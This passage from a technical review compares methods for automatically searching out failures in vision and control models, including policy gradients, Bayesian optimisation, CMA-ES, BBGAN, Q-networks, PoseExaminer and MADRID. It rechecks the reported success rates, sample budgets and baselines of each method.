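| Network | Failures in 1,000 uniform random pairs | Failures in 1,000 pairs from a wide bell curve | Success rate of random optimisation | Success rate of policy gradient |
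|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 7 | 7% | 51% |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 4 | 14% | 43% |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 2 | 23 | 27% | 66% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0 | 2 | 4% | 42% |

Random optimisation normally means taking a random step from the best point so far and keeping it if the error grows. The policy gradient succeeded far more often than random optimisation on every network. This is the paper's best evidence that the learning rule matters, although Ruiz and colleagues don't state how many iterations they allowed random optimisation.

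The policy gradient also looks better than uniform random sampling. At the rates in the table, 200 uniformly sampled pairs would contain a failure about 18% of the time for the first two networks and 33% of the time for the third, while the policy gradient succeeded 51%, 43% and 66% of the time. By the same calculation, 200 pairs sampled from the wide bell curve would contain a failure 75%, 55%, 99% and 33% of the time for the four networks, which beats the policy gradient on three of them.

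The standard deviation of that wide curve was half the width of the allowed range, so nearly a third of its values fall outside the range. The paper doesn't explain what happened to them. If the team kept them, the random baseline tested stranger faces than the search could. If the team moved each one to the nearest limit, many parameters were exactly at an extreme, and a tester could find failures just by drawing extreme faces.

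Ruiz and colleagues also claim that their method was "400% more sample efficient" than random sampling on the first network. The search found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, compared with 1 in 1,000 for uniform sampling. That is about 4 times the rate, but the ratio is very uncertain because uniform sampling found only one failure. Using a standard 95% confidence interval for the uniform sampling rate, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 160. Sampling from the wide bell curve found 7 failures in 1,000 pairs, a higher rate than the search achieved.

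This way of counting also understates the search's efficiency, because the search stops at its first failure. If the 49 unsuccessful runs used all 200 iterations, they account for 9,800 of the total, which leaves about 55 iterations for each successful run. A search that continued past its first failure would probably find more quickly, since its policy would already be centred near a failure. However, each iteration may involve several pairs of faces, in which case the search used more images than the iteration count suggests. Ruiz and colleagues don't give the number of pairs per iteration.

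### Choosing one factor at a time

A bell curve has one centre, and with the same fixed variance in every direction it treats the parameters as independent. Shu and colleagues used a more flexible policy for their nine light and camera settings. It chooses the settings in sequence, and each choice can depend on the earlier ones:

$$P(s) = \prod_{c=1}^{9} P(\psi^c \mid \psi^1, \dots, \psi^{c-1}),$$

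where $\psi^c$ is the value of the $c$-th setting. An LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next, computes the probabilities. At the first step it assigns a probability to each of the 100 possible values of the nearby light's brightness, and the program draws one. The network then takes that value as input and produces 100 probabilities for the strength of the sun, and so on until all nine settings have a value.

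Suppose the policy picks a bright light half the time, and puts the camera overhead with probability 0.8 if the light is bright but only 0.1 if it is dim. It then picks a bright light and an overhead camera together with probability 0.4, and a dim light and an overhead camera with probability 0.05. The policy can therefore concentrate on a harmful combination without favouring each part on its own. It can also give high probability to two distant values of the same setting, such as a view from above and a view from below.

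The search again learns by policy gradient, adding the derivatives of the nine log-probabilities and multiplying the sum by the reward. Because an early choice affects all the later ones, the order of the choices might matter. Shu and colleagues tested this on a lamp by putting the camera settings before the lights, and the search found the same weaknesses.

They also planted a weakness to see whether the search would find it. They trained a ResNet34 classifier only on views from within 30 degrees of the horizontal, leaving out views from higher or lower angles. They plotted 200 pictures of a can, half of them random and half from a search of 250 steps. The misclassified pictures included two large groups, one seen from above and the other from below. This test is useful because the weakness was known in advance, but half of the plotted pictures were random, so it doesn't show how much sooner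 the search found the two groups than random sampling would have.

### Bayesian optimisation and the crossover

Shu and colleagues compared this policy with Bayesian optimisation, the approach that Le Coz and colleagues later used for prompts. Instead of a linear regression, their version fits a Gaussian process, which predicts a loss for every untested setting and also estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Settings close to tested ones get confident predictions, and distant ones get uncertain predictions. The next setting to test is the one with the highest upper confidence bound,

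$$a(s) = m(s) + \kappa\, u(s),$$

where $m(s)$ is the predicted loss, $u(s)$ is the uncertainty and $\kappa$ controls how much the search values uncertainty. If one setting has a predicted loss of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.50 with 0.20, then $\kappa = 2$ gives them scores of 0.80 and 0.90. The search tests the second, even though its predicted loss is lower, because it could be much worse for the model than the prediction suggests.

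The next table shows the probability that each classifier assigned to the true class, averaged over one object from each of the 55 classes. A lower probability means a more damaging search.

| Classifier | Search | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |
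| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |

Bayesian optimisation leads after 100 steps, but reinforcement learning is far ahead by 500. Reinforcement learning starts slowly because its policy begins with probability spread over 100 values for each setting, and each update changes the network's weights only slightly. After 100 steps, it still behaves much like random sampling. The Gaussian process in Bayesian optimisation makes full use of each result immediately.

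Shu and colleagues say the later reversal happens because the reinforcement-learning search "becomes more committed to the weaknesses". Once its policy has concentrated on harmful settings, nearly every draw is harmful, including the last one, which is the one the table reports. Bayesian optimisation with an upper confidence bound keeps trying some settings mainly because their effects are uncertain, so its 500th choice may do the classifier little harm. Its worst setting from all 500 steps could be much more damaging than the reported 25% suggests. A score based on the worst setting found so far would be closer to the maximum that Shu and colleagues set out to estimate, and it would probably narrow the gap between the two methods.

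The two searches may also have used different numbers of images. The reinforcement-learning search ran for 500 steps with a batch size of 32, so it used 16,000 images if it rendered a full batch at each step. Bayesian optimisation used about 500 images. The paper leaves it unclear whether the reinforcement-learning search rendered full batches, because the written procedure tests one setting per step.

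The comparison does not include random sampling with the same budget. The starting column shows a single random setting for each object, and the average true-class probability there is already only 60% to 69%. If even one random setting in ten made AlexNet misclassify the object, 50 random settings would include a failure more than 99% of the time. The learned policy adds the ability to produce failures repeatedly, which makes it easier to see what they have in common.

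In another experiment, Shu and colleagues trained ResNet34 on fewer pictures of each object and ran both searches for 200 steps. As the number of pictures per object fell from ten to one, the true-class probability fell from 64% to 19% under reinforcement learning and from 50% to 11% under Bayesian optimisation. They use this to check that weaker models score lower under the examiner. The results show that they do, but Shu and colleagues don't report how these models did at random settings, where the weaker ones would presumably have scored lower too.

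### CMA-ES

The evolution strategy CMA-ES, which Galella and colleagues ran in reverse to find settings where a classifier succeeds, also draws from a bell curve. Unlike the policy of Ruiz and colleagues, it learns the shape of the curve as well as its centre. Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*, give a simplified version of its update. After each batch, the search keeps the few settings $\rho_i$ with the highest losses and gives each a weight $w_i$ in proportion to its loss, so that the weights add up to one. It then computes a new covariance $C$, which sets the width and shape of the curve, and moves the centre $\mu$:

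$$C_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i\,(\rho_i - \mu)(\rho_i - \mu)^{\top}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \alpha \sum_i w_i\,(\rho_i - \mu).$$

The full algorithm also adjusts its step size. In an example with one parameter, the search starts with a centre of 0 and a variance of 0.1, and the batch is 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.4, with losses of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The algorithm keeps the two samples with the highest losses, 0.5 and 0.3, and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\alpha = 1$, the centre moves to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the variance becomes 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.186. The curve has moved right and widened, so the algorithm will take larger steps in the next batch. Once the best samples lie close to the centre, the same formula narrows the curve again.

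With several parameters, the covariance also records which ones cause errors together, such as a raised camera with a low light. But the number of distinct entries to learn grows quickly, from 28 for 7 parameters to 153 for 17 and 1,953 for 62. A few hundred images aren't enough to determine nearly 2,000 entries.

Venkatesh and colleagues compared the methods on equal budgets, which few others did. They trained a classifier on renders of 56 traffic signs and allowed each search 225 evaluations per scene. A search could change each parameter by up to 20% of its range. In one version it could change 7 parameters, for the camera and the position of the light. In the other it could change 17, which added the light's colour and the sign's material. The classifier got about 95% of ordinary renders right. The table gives the share of test scenes it still got right at the worst setting each search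 found.

| Search | 7 parameters | 17 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 60% | 38% |
| CMA-ES | 53% | 32% |
| Random starts, then gradient steps | 51% | 23% |
| CMA-ES with gradient steps | 46% | 20% |

CMA-ES beat random search by only 6 or 7 points. The test set had one scene per sign, so the gap was about four signs. Gradients helped more, especially with 17 parameters, but a tester with black-box access can't compute them.

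All four searches also missed many failures. When Venkatesh and colleagues used a dense grid with gradient steps, which took 15,300 evaluations per scene, the share of scenes classified correctly in the 7-parameter version fell to 27%. A developer who relied on CMA-ES with 225 evaluations would have thought the classifier was about twice as robust as it was.

The success of CMA-ES also depends on how many failures there are to find. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) started from ShapeNet renders that a classifier had labelled correctly and used CMA-ES to look for an error close by. With a ResNet18, they found one in 71% of cases by moving the camera, by an average of 1.83% of its range, and in 42% of cases by changing the light. With a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, they found errors near 85% of correct renders.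 However, the ResNet18 was right on only 75% of random renders of the same objects, and the transformer on 58%. The network that was most accurate on random renders, at 82%, was also the hardest to break by moving the camera, which caused errors in 45% of cases. When a quarter or more of all settings cause errors, finding one near most correct images isn't surprising, and Madan and colleagues don't report how often random sampling in the same neighbourhood would find one.

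### BBGAN and a distribution of failures

The searches described so far look for one bad setting or one group of bad settings. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) wanted a generator that could produce many different failures on demand. They tested YOLOv3 on Blender renders of 12 classes of object, such as trucks and bicycles. The simulator had eight parameters, including the distance and direction of the camera and the direction of the light. They counted a setting as a failure if YOLOv3's confidence in the true class was 0.3 or less.

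Their method, BBGAN, begins with random sampling. For each class, the team rendered 20,000 random settings and kept the 100 with the lowest confidence. They then trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, on those 100 lists of numbers. One of its two neural networks, the generator, turns random noise into new lists, and the other, the discriminator, is trained to tell them apart from the 100 real ones. As training makes the generator's lists harder to distinguish from the real ones, they come to resemble the worst settings from the random sample. A further stage, called boosting, adds the generator's settings to the original pool, selects the worst 100 again and trains a new GAN on them.

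To compare methods, they drew 250 settings per class from each and measured the share that caused a failure. This differs from a search's success rate because every setting counts. Averaged over the 12 classes, random settings caused failures 45.7% of the time, BBGAN's settings 74.5%, and BBGAN's with boosting 80.5%. A single bell curve fitted to the same 100 worst settings reached only 47.0%, hardly better than random. One likely reason is that the worst settings form several separate groups, such as views from above the front and above the rear, and a single bell curve also covers the harmless settings between them. A mixture of ten bell curves, which can fit separate groups, reached only 49.0%, perhaps because 100 examples are too few to fit ten curves in eight dimensions.

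Bayesian optimisation reached 56.1% with 10,000 steps, half the number of renders in BBGAN's initial sample. Small differences in this comparison mean little, because the paper gives a rate of 37.1% for the "full set", apparently all 240,000 random renders, and that should be close to the 45.7% for random settings.

A generator could also score 100% by repeating a single failing setting, a known problem with GANs. Hamdi and colleagues checked that BBGAN's settings varied and differed from their nearest neighbours in the training data. Nearly half of random settings already cause failures, so finding one doesn't require a GAN. BBGAN is useful for describing where the worst failures lie, which requires 20,000 renders per class.

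The same paper suggests that the number of parameters matters. On a self-driving system with three parameters, a Gaussian process fitted to 1,000 random runs also produced failures 100% of the time, so BBGAN could not improve on it. On drone races whose track depended on five movable points, the Gaussian process produced failures 44% of the time, compared with 92% for the boosted version of BBGAN.

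### A Q-network with 125 choices

Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, used a different kind of reinforcement learning. They altered ImageNet photographs instead of rendering scenes, with five levels each of rotation, darkness and colour saturation, which makes 125 combinations. Their search uses a deep Q-network, which estimates a value $Q(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ on image $s$. This is the total reward that the search can expect from then on. After each action, which earns a reward $r$ and leads to a new image $s'$, the standard update is

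$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. If the current estimate is 1.0, the reward is 2.0, the discounted value of the next image is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 1.0 + 0.1 × (2.0 + 0.5 − 1.0) = 1.15.

The search has two modes, which Sagar and colleagues call macroscopic and microscopic. In the macroscopic mode, each action applies a complete combination of changes, such as a strong rotation with slight darkening, so the search can jump to any of the 125 combinations. In the microscopic mode, the search changes the image in small steps from a chosen starting point and loses 5 points of reward for each step, so it learns to reach a failure in few steps. It mostly darkened the image in this mode, which suggests that darkening hurt the model's performance most.

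The search gets a reward of −1 when the classifier is correct. When the classifier is wrong, the reward rises with its confidence and is roughly $K \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the highest class probability and $K$ is a constant. A mistake made with 90% confidence gives a reward of 2.2$K$, while one made with 30% confidence gives −0.85$K$. The search therefore concentrates on high-confidence mistakes and avoids low-confidence ones.

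There are only 125 combinations, so an obvious alternative is to test them all. In the paper's random search, 1,000 steps took 10.3 seconds with AlexNet, 25.6 seconds with ResNet50 and 288.1 seconds with EfficientNetV2. At those speeds, testing every combination on 50 photographs would take about one minute, three minutes and half an hour respectively, and would give a complete table of error rates without any learning.

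*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) measures how quickly the advantage of learning over random choice shrinks as a search covers more of a finite set. The tests came from a pool of 824, with more weight given to serious failures. With 50 tests, the best adaptive method found 86% of what a perfect choice would have found, and random choice found 24%. With 700 tests, the adaptive methods found more than 99% and random choice a little over 80%. Learning makes more sense in the largest space that Sagar and colleagues tried, which has 15,625 combinations. At the same speeds, testing all of them on 50 photographs would take more than two hours with AlexNet and about 62 hours with EfficientNetV2.

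The Q-network's reported failure "count" is much higher than the baselines', but the baselines were doing a different task. According to the appendix, they chose which class of photograph to test and didn't learn which alteration to apply. For AlexNet, the Q-network's count is 499, compared with 33 for random search and at most 44 for the other baselines. For EfficientNetV2, it is 109, compared with 13 for random search.

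The count is probably for the combination that failed most often. It can't be the total number of errors, because AlexNet gets 43% of unaltered ImageNet photographs wrong, so 1,000 steps of random search should produce more than 400 errors, not 33. The entropy figures, which measure how evenly a search spreads its choices, support this reading. A search that used all 125 combinations equally would have an entropy of 6.97 bits. The AlexNet baselines all scored between 6.91 and 6.94, while the Q-network scored 5.69, roughly what a search would get by using only 52 combinations equally. The Q-network repeated the same failures more often, but that doesn't mean it found more kinds of failure.

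The same team's follow-up, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (2024), shows this more clearly. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake compared a Q-network with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, on an image generator. In the row of results now labelled "Max Count", the Q-network scored 812, against 26 for PPO and 47 for A2C. Yet its total reward was the lowest of the three, and its entropy was 1.67, compared with 5.95 for PPO and 5.60 for A2C. The researchers conclude that a Q-network is good at finding one failure quickly, but that finding several may take several independent runs. PPO and A2C try a wider range of actions because they sample from a probability distribution instead of picking the action with the highest value.

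### Comparisons from 2026

The networks in these experiments are old, so their failure rates don't show how often current systems fail. AlexNet dates from 2012, ResNet34 from 2016 and YOLOv3 from 2018, and Ruiz and colleagues trained their face networks on fewer than half a million photographs. The relative merits of the search methods may apply better to current systems. Several studies from 2026 compare such methods on newer or different targets, but none repeats the face or ShapeNet experiments with a current vision model.

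The study closest in purpose, *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), compares a guided search, PROBE, with random search on three versions of a laptop-refurbishing robot's detection model. PROBE found failures more often on all three and needed smaller changes to the images. On a combined measure of search quality, PROBE scored 0.147 on one model, against 0.094 for random search, and 0.112 against 0.056 on another, but only 0.025 against 0.020 on the third.

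A larger gap appears in work on world models, which predict what will happen after an action and help robots to plan. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran each search method 64 times, with 64 queries per run to find a serious prediction error among 12,016 possible starting conditions. Random search succeeded in 10.9% of runs, a Gaussian process with an upper confidence bound in 40.6%, and their own method, BasinLens, in 54.7%. BasinLens combines the Gaussian process with small edits to the worst conditions found so far, changing one value at a time. The advantage over random search is clear, but the difference between BasinLens and the Gaussian process alone (35 successful runs against 26) could be chance (p = 0.061). Shi and colleagues also found that standard search can still be better when there are few parameters or when all of them are of the same kind.

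*Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) searches for rotations of a 3D object that restore a model's accuracy. CMA-ES reached a good result in fewer evaluations than random search. Gradient ascent levelled off well below CMA-ES, and extending the budgets to as many as 8,192 evaluations made little difference. By itself, gradient ascent can stop at the first local peak it reaches. Gradient steps had helped on traffic signs because each search also tried many starting points.

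*DreamTest* (2026) compares methods of searching for situations in which a trained control system fails, counting only new failures. The best method depended on the task. Hill climbing, which repeatedly tries to improve on the best situation found so far, did best on a parking task, with an average of 14.5 new failures out of 50 proposed situations. Ranking a fresh pool of candidates by predicted risk did best on the other two tasks, with 21.5 for a walking humanoid and 12.2 for a small self-driving car. Random testing found fewer than one in the parking and car tasks. On the car, the searches that started from known failures used many of their proposals to find those same failures again.

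## How several search agents divide the space

Once a search agent's policy centres on one failure, nearly all of its later samples repeat it. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, where they used reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways a self-driving car could fail. The search kept finding the same types of failure, often ones the car could not have avoided. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a larger and more varied set of failures.

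PoseExaminer runs many search agents at once and rewards them for staying apart. It works in two phases. In the first, each agent looks for a pose that the model under test gets wrong. In the second, the agent explores around that pose to find how far the failure extends. Staying apart matters because agents that find the same failure in the first phase will map the same region in the second.

### One agent's search

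Each agent has its own bell-curve policy over the 32 numbers that VPoser decodes into a pose. The curve starts at a random centre. Its variance stays at 0.05, as in the face experiments, so the agent learns only the centre. In Liu and colleagues' pseudocode, the agent tests 50 poses in each iteration and uses their two-dimensional errors to update the centre with the REINFORCE rule. It stops once the three-dimensional error, averaged over the last ten iterations, exceeds 90 mm, or after 300 iterations.

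An agent can't succeed with one lucky pose, because the average over 500 images from a small neighbourhood must exceed the threshold. But the use of two different errors lets an agent pass the 90 mm threshold without learning anything if it happens to start among poses with ambiguous depth.

The printed reward has the same sign error as the one in the face paper by Ruiz and colleagues, which shares two authors with this one. Liu and colleagues define it as

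$$R(z) = c - \text{err}_{2D}(z), \qquad c = 50,$$

and say that each agent maximises it, which would reward small errors. Since most agents ended at errors above 90 mm, the program that produced the results almost certainly rewarded high errors. The constant $c$ has no lasting effect under either sign, because REINFORCE subtracts a running average of the reward and the constant cancels.

In the notes published with their code, Liu and colleagues give a different stopping rule from the one in the pseudocode. They describe searching for the very worst poses, with errors above 300 mm, and suggest stopping at 90 or 120 mm as an option for users who want more normal-looking poses. An agent that continues past the threshold will end on a more extreme pose, which affects the error sizes below.

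### The distance term

With the sign corrected, agent $i$ maximises

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{err}_{2D}(z_i) - c\big] + \mathbb{1}_{\{i \neq b\}}\, \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z_i - z_b \rVert\big], \qquad \gamma = 0.2.$$

The second part is the distance term. It adds 0.2 for each unit of distance between agent $i$'s samples and those of another agent, $b$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}_{\{i \neq b\}}$ is 1 when the two are different agents and 0 when they are the same. (Reversing the sign of the whole objective wouldn't have repaired the paper's version. The agents would then look for large errors, but they would also move towards each other.)

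Neither the paper nor its supplement says which agent $b$ is, and both also use $b$ for the running average of the reward. The notation probably comes from P3S, a method for training simulated robots to walk, which Jung, Park and Sung (2020) describe in *Population-Guided Parallel Policy Search for Reinforcement Learning*. Their formula has the same indicator and distance, and defines $b$ as "the index of the best learner". But P3S minimises its objective, so the distance term pulls the other learners towards the best one, whereas in PoseExaminer the same term would push them away. Liu and colleagues don't cite P3S, so the connection is an inference from the notation.

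The paper's wording, however, suggests that each agent maximises its average distance to all the others. The paper says that agents avoid regions close to "the other agents", in the plural, and the pseudocode calls the quantity a "mean population distance".

Both readings have a weakness. If $b$ is the best agent, the other 319 move away from it, but nothing keeps them away from each other. If the term is an average over the population, a close neighbour has very little influence, because the gradient of a distance is a unit vector pointing away from the other agent, however near or far that agent is. In an average over 319 others, an agent almost on top of agent $i$ contributes a push of only 0.2/319, or about 0.0006. The other 318 contribute the rest, and their combined push is mostly outward, away from VPoser's most common poses, which lie in the middle of the space.

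Averages of this kind can even favour duplicates. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a population can score a high average distance by splitting into a few tight clusters that are far apart. For example, if four agents are evenly spaced on a line from −2 to 2, the average distance between two agents is 2.22. With two agents at each end, it is 2.67, although there are now only two different positions.

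They propose a measure that doesn't reward this. It starts with a table of similarities between every two agents, in which 1 means identical and values near 0 mean very different:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}{2 l^2}\right), \qquad \text{diversity} = \det K,$$

where $x_i$ describes the behaviour of agent $i$ and $l$ sets how close two agents must be to count as similar. The determinant is a kind of volume, and it falls to zero as soon as two agents are identical, because two rows of the table are then the same. With $l = 1$, the four evenly spaced agents score 0.54 and the two pairs score 0. Parker-Holder and colleagues also avoid a fixed weight. Their method switches the weight between 0 and 0.5 during training, according to which value has recently led to better rewards, so that agents that are already doing well don't have to move just to be different.

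### Two agents on a plane

A small example shows when the distance term changes the outcome. Suppose the simulator has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the examined model's error, up to a constant, is

$$E(x, y) = -\tfrac{1}{4}(x^2 - 1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(y - 1)^2.$$

This surface has two equal peaks, at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are the failures to find. Its slope is $x - x^3$ in the $x$ direction and $1 - y$ in the $y$ direction. Agent 1 starts at (0.5, 0) and agent 2 at (0.1, 0), so both are nearer to the right-hand peak. To keep the arithmetic simple, each agent follows the exact slope rather than an estimate from samples.

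| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in $x$ at the start | 0.375 | 0.099 |
| Final position without the distance term | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Push from the distance term | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total in $x$ at the start | 0.575 | −0.101 |
| Final position with the distance term | (1.09, 1) | (−1.09, 1) |

Without the term, both agents climb the right-hand peak and the search finds the same failure twice. The term pushes agent 2 left more strongly than the slope pulls it right, so the agent crosses the midline and climbs the other peak. The push continues at the peaks, so the agents end slightly beyond them, farther apart but at slightly lower error.

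The term changes where agent 2 ends up only if agent 2 starts within about 0.21 of the midline. If it starts at $x = 0.3$, the slope there is 0.273, which is more than the push, so both agents end on the right-hand peak, 0.21 apart.

It also depends on the units of the error. In the example, each peak is 0.25 higher than the ridge between them. If the peaks were 25 mm higher than the ridge, with the weight still at 0.2, the slopes in $x$ would be a hundred times steeper and agent 2 would have to start within 0.002 of the midline. Liu and colleagues don't give the unit of their two-dimensional error, but a constant of 50 suggests values in the tens. Each of VPoser's 32 numbers is limited to between −2 and 2, so two agents can be at most 22.6 apart and the distance term can add at most 4.5 to an agent's objective. If errors vary by tens of millimetres between poses, the term will usually matter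 only where the error is nearly flat.

### Success rates at a 90 mm threshold

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues ran 320 agents against each of four models. Each agent could run for up to 300 iterations with 50 images per iteration, or 15,000 images in all, so the first phase could use up to 4.8 million images per model. The total would be lower if successful agents stopped early. The bodies had an average shape and faced the camera.

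| Examined model | Success rate | Average error on real 3DPW | Mean error in the failures found | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMR | 97.5% | not given | 225 mm | 448 mm |
| SPIN | 95.0% | 96.9 mm | 170 mm | 353 mm |
| HMR-EFT | 84.1% | 85.2 mm | 161 mm | 337 mm |
| PARE | 75.3% | 82.0 mm | 150 mm | 301 mm |

For PARE, 241 of the 320 agents found a failure. But the 90 mm threshold is so close to the ordinary errors of PARE and SPIN that some agents may have started among poses whose errors already exceeded it. Liu and colleagues don't report the errors at the random starting points, or how many random poses exceed 90 mm, so the success rates alone don't show how much the agents learned. Their comparison with random sampling is about using the images for further training.

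The team's clothing experiment also shows how sensitive the success rate is. Liu and colleagues rendered the 3DPW poses in five outfits and separately repeated the search with each outfit. From the easiest outfit to the hardest, PARE's average error on the 3DPW poses rose only from 78.3 to 84.3 mm, while the search's success rate rose from 74.2% to 88.2%. The mean error in the failures changed much less, from 151 to 160 mm.

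Mean error is therefore the stronger evidence. By construction it must be above 90 mm or very close to it, so only the amount above that threshold is informative. PARE's mean error is 150 mm, which is 60 mm over the threshold and 1.8 times its average on 3DPW. An average joint error that large is a serious mistake on a clean picture of a single person. The figure depends on the second phase, because it comes from 200 poses sampled from the region around each failure.

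The ranking of the models looks fairly secure. If the agents behaved independently, a success rate near 75% from 320 agents would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The 9-point gap between PARE and HMR-EFT is then unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2.5-point gap between HMR and SPIN could be. The models rank in the same order by mean error.

These figures don't show how many different failures there are. The 241 successful agents could have found 241 separate weaknesses in PARE, or the same twenty about a dozen times each. When the team let the search change body shape, every agent ended on a very thin or a very heavy body, so hundreds of successes can represent only two failure modes. *DreamTest*, the 2026 comparison of search methods for control systems, treats the number of new failures and the number of distinct failure behaviours as separate questions, and a success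 rate doesn't measure either.

### Comparison with independent restarts

The obvious alternative to coordinated agents is to run the same search many times from random starting points and let the runs ignore each other. Ruiz and colleagues did this with their 100 runs on faces. Restarts need no communication, and they cover common failures well. Suppose that 1% of starting points lead to a particular failure. The chance that at least one of 320 independent runs finds it is

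$$1 - 0.99^{320} \approx 96\%.$$

For a failure reached from only 0.1% of starting points, the chance is 27%. A distance term can help most with these rarer failures by moving agents away from places others have covered.

In 32 dimensions, random starting points are also far apart. If they follow a standard bell curve, the distribution VPoser's training aims for, two of them are typically 8 units apart. Even the closest pair among 320 would probably be about 4 apart, while an agent's samples lie only about 1.3 from its own centre. The agents therefore start by searching separate regions, though they could still converge later. Distance in VPoser's numbers is an imperfect guide to how much the bodies differ, since two agents that are far apart can still be testing similar ones.

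A tester could check whether the distance term beats restarts by running the 320 agents twice on the same budget, once with $\gamma = 0.2$ and once with $\gamma = 0$, and counting the distinct failures in each run. Liu and colleagues report no such experiment.

The code released by Liu and colleagues switches the distance term off. According to their notes, running 40 agents at once took eight graphics processors with at least 24 GB of memory each. Without the term, a user with less hardware can run 10 agents four times instead. The released search therefore consists of independent restarts. When the team used the failures it found for further training, PARE's error on 3DPW averaged 75.4 mm over ten repetitions, compared with 74.4 mm in the paper. This suggests that the term isn't essential for that purpose, but the comparison wasn't controlled and didn't measure how varied the failures were.

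The P3S experiments offer some indirect evidence about coupling. Jung and colleagues compared four learners guided by the best one with four that shared their recorded experience but otherwise learned separately. On four standard movement tasks, the separate learners finished ahead on two, a hopping robot and a two-legged walker. When the team made rewards rarer, the guided learners did better on three of the four. But P3S adjusts how strongly it pulls learners toward the best one during training, to keep them a chosen distance from it, whereas PoseExaminer uses a fixed weight. More importantly, P3S is designed to find a single good policy. It can succeed when three of its four learners find nothing useful, so its results provide little evidence about finding many different failures.

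### Archives that keep the worst case of each kind

In quality-diversity search, the tester chooses a few features that describe a scene and divides their possible values into cells. The search keeps an archive of the worst failure found so far in each cell. In the basic algorithm, MAP-Elites, each step takes a scene from the archive, changes it slightly at random, tests the result and works out which cell it belongs to. The new scene enters the archive if its cell is empty or if the examined model does worse on it than on the scene already there. Near-copies of one failure take up only one cell, so the search has to find different scenes to fill the others.

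*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in a system called MADRID, which tests TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to play simulated football. TiZero's players receive lists of 268 numbers rather than images, so it isn't a vision model, but the search method would be the same. MADRID changes the starting positions of the ball and of 20 players. Its archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and has a separate copy of this grid for each of 51 reference players (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots), for a total of 8,160 cells.

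The score of a starting position is the regret, which measures how much better a reference player does from there than TiZero:

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero}).$$

$V(A, B)$ is the average result over four repetitions, where a repetition counts as 1 if $A$ scores first, −1 if $B$ does, and 0 if there is no goal. If the reference player scores first against TiZero in three repetitions and the fourth has no goal, its value is 0.75. If TiZero, starting from the same side, concedes to a copy of itself all four times, its value is −1 and the regret is 0.75 − (−1) = 1.75. Using regret addresses a problem that Corso and colleagues had, because if a position is hopeless for everyone, the reference player also does badly and the regret stays low. High regret means that a better result was possible. Similarly, an error by a vision model counts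 as a failure only if a person could still give the right answer.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. One drew positions at random without an archive, and its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is stronger than the reference players in ordinary positions. Part of its disadvantage comes from the measurement, which counts only the highest regret in each cell for a search with an archive but every position drawn for this baseline. The second, more informative baseline kept an archive but drew every new position from scratch instead of altering earlier finds. It nearly matched MADRID at first but then fell behind, so starting from known failures helped beyond the benefit of keeping the worst case in each cell.

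In MADRID's final archive, the reference players scored against TiZero from about 70% of the positions within 128 time steps (a full match has 3,000). In the videos, TiZero made recognisable mistakes, such as passing to players who were clearly offside and shooting at its own goal. The regret estimates are probably a little too high, because each is based on only four noisy repetitions and the archive keeps the highest estimates, some of which are high by chance.

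*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also supports this approach, reporting that standard quality-diversity algorithms found more diverse faults in trained control systems than frameworks built specifically to test such systems.

A grid is practical only with a short list of features. Splitting the range of each of VPoser's 32 numbers in half would already create 4.3 billion cells. The tester therefore has to choose two or three features in advance, and the archive ignores differences in everything else. If two unrelated failures in MADRID share a ball position and a reference player, the archive keeps only the worse one. PoseExaminer's distance uses all 32 numbers, so the tester doesn't have to choose features, but it only encourages variety, while an archive enforces it for the chosen features.

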